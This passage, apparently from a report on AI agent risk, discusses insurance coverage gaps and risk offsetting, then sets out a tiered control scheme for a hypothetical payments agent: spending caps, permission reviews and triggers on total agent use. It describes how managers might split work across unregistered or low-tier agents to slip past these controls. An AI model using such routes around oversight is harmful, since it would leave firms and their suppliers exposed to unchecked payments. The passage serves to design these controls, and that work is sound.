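According to Trout and colleagues, most of the risk from agents falls under older policies that don't mention it, so insurers charge nothing for it. A deployer with such a policy can add agents without paying a higher premium. But it can't be sure the insurer will pay, because the deployer and the developer may dispute who is at fault. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* points out that the deployer may blame the developer while the developer says the customer set the agent up wrongly. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that insurers are also unsure whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker under their existing definitions.

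Some insurers have started to exclude AI. The body that drafts standard US policy wording released its first AI exclusions for general liability insurance in January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Another common policy, technology errors and omissions insurance, covers companies that supply technology but not those that deploy it, according to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence. An exclusion makes the deploying firm bear its own losses, which should make it more careful, but a supplier may go unpaid if the firm can't afford the damages.

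Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe newer insurance add-ons that restore cover for AI under specific conditions. These could suit a tier scheme well. If the policy applies only while the payments agent stays under a set limit, the director can't raise that limit without risking the cover.

Insurance could also cause offsetting. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors, and over 90% wanted insurance designed for AI. They see this as a reason to build the insurance market, so that firms can adopt agents with confidence. In Trammell's model, however, this kind of restraint leaves room for a large offset. A policy protects the firm's money without making the agent safer, so a newly insured firm could give its agent more work while its suppliers face more mistakes.

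### The payments agent under one scheme

Suppose the firm's payments agent pays 400 invoices a month, worth about $200,000, and the firm adopts a scheme with four parts.

| Part | Offset it addresses | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum controls in every tier | Moving agents to a lower tier | Harmless agents carry the controls too | Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of dangerous test commands; no test of its effect on avoidance |
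| Cap of $5,000 a payment and $250,000 a month | Wider use and larger payments | Clerks must pay the other invoices | Economic models; Terminal 3's payroll agent works under a similar limit, with no published effect on harm |
| Review when permissions change | Gradual growth in what the agent may do | Delays and assessors' time | Claude Code data show the problem, but nobody has tested the remedy |
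| Reassessment when total low-tier use passes a set level | Growth in the number of agents, and splitting | False alarms | None |

An agent keeps the minimum controls (a login, a log, limited access to data, an automated check on actions and an off-switch) even if its owner gets it into a lower tier. In the earlier example where two of 20 high-risk agents escaped the top tier, minimum controls that prevented a third of those two agents' incidents would have cut the offset share from 30% to about 13%. The firm should also require its supplier to test the agent. Otherwise, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues, the supplier might leave the testing to the firm.

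The firm's bank enforces the cap, and the insurer makes it a condition of cover. If every other control fails, the agent can lose at most $250,000 in a month. Clerks pay the larger invoices themselves, which adds ten hours of work a month (60 invoices at ten minutes each). Trammell recommends looking for safety measures that people take a long time to compensate for, and the firm builds in some of that delay by reconsidering the cap only once a year, on a fixed date.

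After a year without a bad payment, the finance director asks to raise the limit to $20,000 and let the agent pay new suppliers. An assessor from outside the finance department reviews the request and asks what the controls stopped during the year. Suppose the agent proposed 12 bad payments, of which the automated check caught ten and the clerk two. The clean record is then weak evidence of how the agent would do with suppliers that have no file to check against. The assessor might allow larger payments to known suppliers but no payments to new ones. Only changes that add to the agent's powers, such as a new tool, a higher limit or a standing permission, should need a review, because staff would look for a way around the scheme if every small edit had to wait.

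A manager who dislikes that decision could register a second agent in the low tier that only drafts payments to new suppliers, and have staff release the drafts unread. The trigger on total low-tier use is meant to catch this, even if the manager splits the work among several agents, because the total stays the same. But if low-tier agents already perform 20,000 actions a month, 400 new drafts add only 2%, which may be too little to set off the trigger. The firm would have to weight each action by the money or data at stake, so that a draft payment counts for far more than a summary.

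When low-tier use passes the set level, the firm should rescore a sample of agents and strengthen the minimum controls if necessary. Freezing new agents would be simpler, but it could lead departments to use unapproved tools or rush to register agents before the freeze. The trigger also gives each department little reason to limit its own low-tier use, since no single department has much effect on the total.

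The firm's log can't count agents that nobody has registered. If a department gives an outside agent its invoices and a manager's bank login, only the bank's limit can still apply, and only if it covers every payment from the account. Clerks would then need a separate route for their own large payments, with a second person to release them.
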